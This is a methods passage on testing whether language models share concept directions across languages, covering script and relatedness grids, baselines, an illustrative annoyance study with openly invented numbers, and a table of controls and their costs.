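Polish can be paired with Czech, Ukrainian, Vietnamese and Korean. Comparing the Czech and Ukrainian pairs shows the effect of script among languages related to Polish, and comparing the Vietnamese and Korean pairs shows it among unrelated ones. Comparing the Czech pair with the Vietnamese pair, and the Ukrainian pair with the Korean pair, shows the effect of relatedness. Because Polish is in every pair, its peculiarities are less likely to explain the differences. The amounts of web text in the other four languages are of the same order of magnitude, though a particular model's training data may be less balanced.

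Published comparisons often cover only two of the four combinations of language relatedness and script. *Alignment without Transfer* paired English with German and French, which are related to it and use the same script, and with Arabic and Chinese, which are unrelated and use other scripts. As the paper acknowledges, such a small design can't separate the effect of script from the effects of the particular languages. Zhang and colleagues' three pairs with different scripts are all related languages, so their comparison has no unrelated pair in different scripts.

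Even a full grid has this problem if each cell contains only one language. Korean differs from Vietnamese in word order and in many other ways besides script. Two or three languages per cell would help, and so would a language with two scripts, such as Serbian.

### Baselines in a model with no shared tokens

A recent experiment with artificial languages shows how to choose baselines when the languages share nothing on the surface. In *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*, Riemenschneider and Frank (2026) trained small models on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. With 113 numbers, from 0 to 112, 5 + 108 is 0. Each model learned addition in two "languages" with separate tokens for everything, including the numbers, the equals sign and the task marker.

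For each answer in each language, Riemenschneider and Frank averaged the activations at the equals sign and subtracted that language's overall mean. The cosine between the two languages' vectors for the same number was only 0.015. But the vectors for both languages lay in nearly the same eight-dimensional subspace, with an overlap of 0.944 on a scale where 1 means identical.

Two baselines help to interpret that overlap. Random subspaces of the same size had an overlap of 0.211, so chance can't explain the result. The second baseline compared the same language across independently trained models, to test whether any model trained in this way would put its answers in the same part of the space. The overlap was 0.216, about the same as for random subspaces, so the similarity came from the two languages sharing one model.

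They applied the same controls to an intervention. Removing the subspace computed from one language lowered accuracy in the other by 98.9 percentage points, while removing a subspace from an independent model lowered it by 0.1. When the models also learned to pick the larger of two numbers, removing random subspaces lowered accuracy by 23 points in the same test. Because the baseline can change this much with the training task, each condition needs its own baseline.

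When models learned to pick the larger number as well as to add, the cosine between matching numbers in the two languages rose from 0.015 to 0.843. Addition alone doesn't determine which number is which. If every number is doubled, 3 + 4 = 7 becomes 6 + 8 = 14, which is still correct, so training on addition doesn't push the model to match 7 in one language with 7 in the other. Picking the larger number fixes the numbers' order and removes this ambiguity. To control for the extra training, other models learned a second copy of addition instead, and their cosine stayed at 0.003.

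The experiment also shows that a low average cosine can hide a strong match on one concept. Models that learned only subtraction had an average cosine of −0.008, but the cosine for zero was 0.907. Any number minus itself is zero, so subtraction identifies zero, but it doesn't identify any other number. Similarly, a low cosine for harmfulness could hide one type of harm that the languages fully share, so researchers should also report each type separately.

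Random baselines can be too easy to beat. In *Alignment without Transfer*, switching off 100 random neurons lowered the log-probability of a correct answer by less than 0.02, while switching off neurons important for a different fact lowered it by 3 to 7. Only damage beyond that larger amount is evidence that two languages share the neurons for a particular fact. For concept directions, the equivalent baseline compares directions for different concepts, such as the Polish direction for annoyance and the Korean direction for another concept. It should be computed for every language pair, because baselines can differ greatly between pairs, as the distances in *Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion* did. *Alignment without Transfer* also excluded answers spelled the same in both languages, such as "Paris".

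### A worked study of annoyance

The following study combines these controls. Its design is realistic, but its cosines are invented. The researcher uses the Polish grid to test whether a model has a language-general direction for annoyance.

The dataset covers 300 topics, such as a late parcel, and each topic has one annoyed and one pleased message in English. A translation program translates these messages into the other five languages. The researcher records the activation at the end of each message in one middle layer and computes every direction as a difference in means.

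Before comparing languages, the researcher measures split-half agreement within each one, keeping both messages about a topic in the same half. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) uses this method for pleased and annoyed messages in English, Hausa and Yoruba. The Polish direction and the direction it is compared with also always come from different topics.

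The study compares pairs of languages instead of comparing each language with a multilingual average. Laurent and colleagues found cosines of 0.937 to 0.997 between single-language sentiment directions and a multilingual one, and called the result a "universal" sentiment axis. Such cosines are higher than cosines between pairs of languages if the multilingual direction includes each language's own data. For example, if five directions of equal length all have cosines of 0.5 with one another, each has a cosine of 0.77 with their average.

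The table shows the cosine with Polish, divided by the highest value that the split-half agreement allows. The script gap is the average for Czech and Vietnamese minus the average for Ukrainian and Korean. The relatedness gap is the average for Czech and Ukrainian minus the average for Vietnamese and Korean. Each row includes the changes made in the rows above it.

| Data (invented results) | Czech | Vietnamese | Ukrainian | Korean | Script gap | Relatedness gap |
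|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translated from English | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Without the heaviest shared tokens | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| With local names | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Native-authored messages | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Same level of politeness in both classes | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

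Suppose that repeating the analysis with resampled topics gives a margin of about ±0.04 for each cosine and each gap. Suppose also that the mismatched contrast stays near 0.10 throughout. This contrast compares the Polish annoyance direction with each partner's direction for messages about deliveries rather than payments.

The researcher would conclude from the first row alone that the model uses one direction for annoyance across languages, and that a different script makes the directions less similar. Removing the heaviest shared tokens lowers all four cosines. Even the Korean cosine falls, because the Polish and Korean texts share exclamation marks and digits.

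Replacing the names lowers the cosines for Czech and Vietnamese by 0.06 but those for Ukrainian and Korean by only 0.02. The Ukrainian and Korean translations already spelled most names in their own scripts. After the replacement, the gap between scripts is too small to distinguish from zero, so most of the apparent effect of script came from the names in the texts.

Next, native speakers write new messages about the same topics. The Vietnamese and Korean cosines fall by 0.11 and 0.13, about twice as much as the other two, perhaps because the translated messages followed an English way of complaining. Related languages now seem to share much more of the concept than unrelated ones.

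Part of that gap also comes from form. Korean verb endings and Vietnamese particles show respect, and they often come at the end of a sentence, close to where the researcher reads the activation. If annoyed writers use fewer of them, the directions for these two languages include a difference in politeness that Polish marks in other ways. When the writers keep the same level of politeness in both classes, the Korean cosine rises from 0.52 to 0.59, because the difference in form had been hiding part of what the languages share. Dropping polite forms is arguably part of being annoyed, so the researcher should decide what the concept includes before seeing the cosines.

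The final row supports a partly shared direction because even for an unrelated language in another script, the cosine is about 0.6 of its maximum, far above the cosine for the mismatched contrast. Script has no detectable effect. The 0.07 gap between related and unrelated languages may be real, but with only two unrelated languages, it could also reflect something peculiar to Vietnamese and Korean. The cosines can't show whether the shared part is annoyance itself or something else, such as asking the shop to do something. To find out, the researcher could write annoyed messages that ask for nothing and pleased ones that make a request, then check which kind scores higher along the direction in Korean.

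### What each control costs

Few projects can afford every control. The cheap ones in this table catch errors in almost any dataset, while the expensive ones make most sense when a claim depends on them:

| Control | Confound it addresses | What it leaves | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script-disjoint pair | Shared spelling of names, cognates and loanwords | Punctuation, digits, words in Latin letters, byte tokens, template tokens | Low, but relatedness and amount of data often change too |
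| Token audit | Shared tokens that are more common in one class | Indirect effects in later layers | Low, plus some lost texts |
| Local names | Names that are more common in one class | Topics, and how familiar the names are | Someone must check each swap |
| One language in two scripts | Script, with wording held constant | Differences in how often the model has seen each script | Low, but few languages qualify |
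| Different items in each language | Content copied by translation | Differences between the source collections | Half the data for each direction |
| Native-authored data | Translation style and copied differences between classes | Differences in topic and between writers | High, especially where writers are few |
| Grid of language pairs | Confusion of script with relatedness | Amount of training data, and quirks of single languages | Data in at least five languages |
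| Split-half agreement | Noise that makes a shared concept look less shared | Any confound present in both halves | Low |
| Shuffled labels | Similarity due to chance | Any surface feature correlated with the labels | Low |
| Mismatched contrast | Similarity common to many directions | Confounds specific to the concept's own dataset | A second contrastive dataset |
| Independently trained model | Structure that any similar model would have | Confounds in the texts | Very high for large models |
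| Steering across scripts | Surface features that don't affect the behavior | Genre, style and task | Moderate, plus a reliable way to judge outputs |
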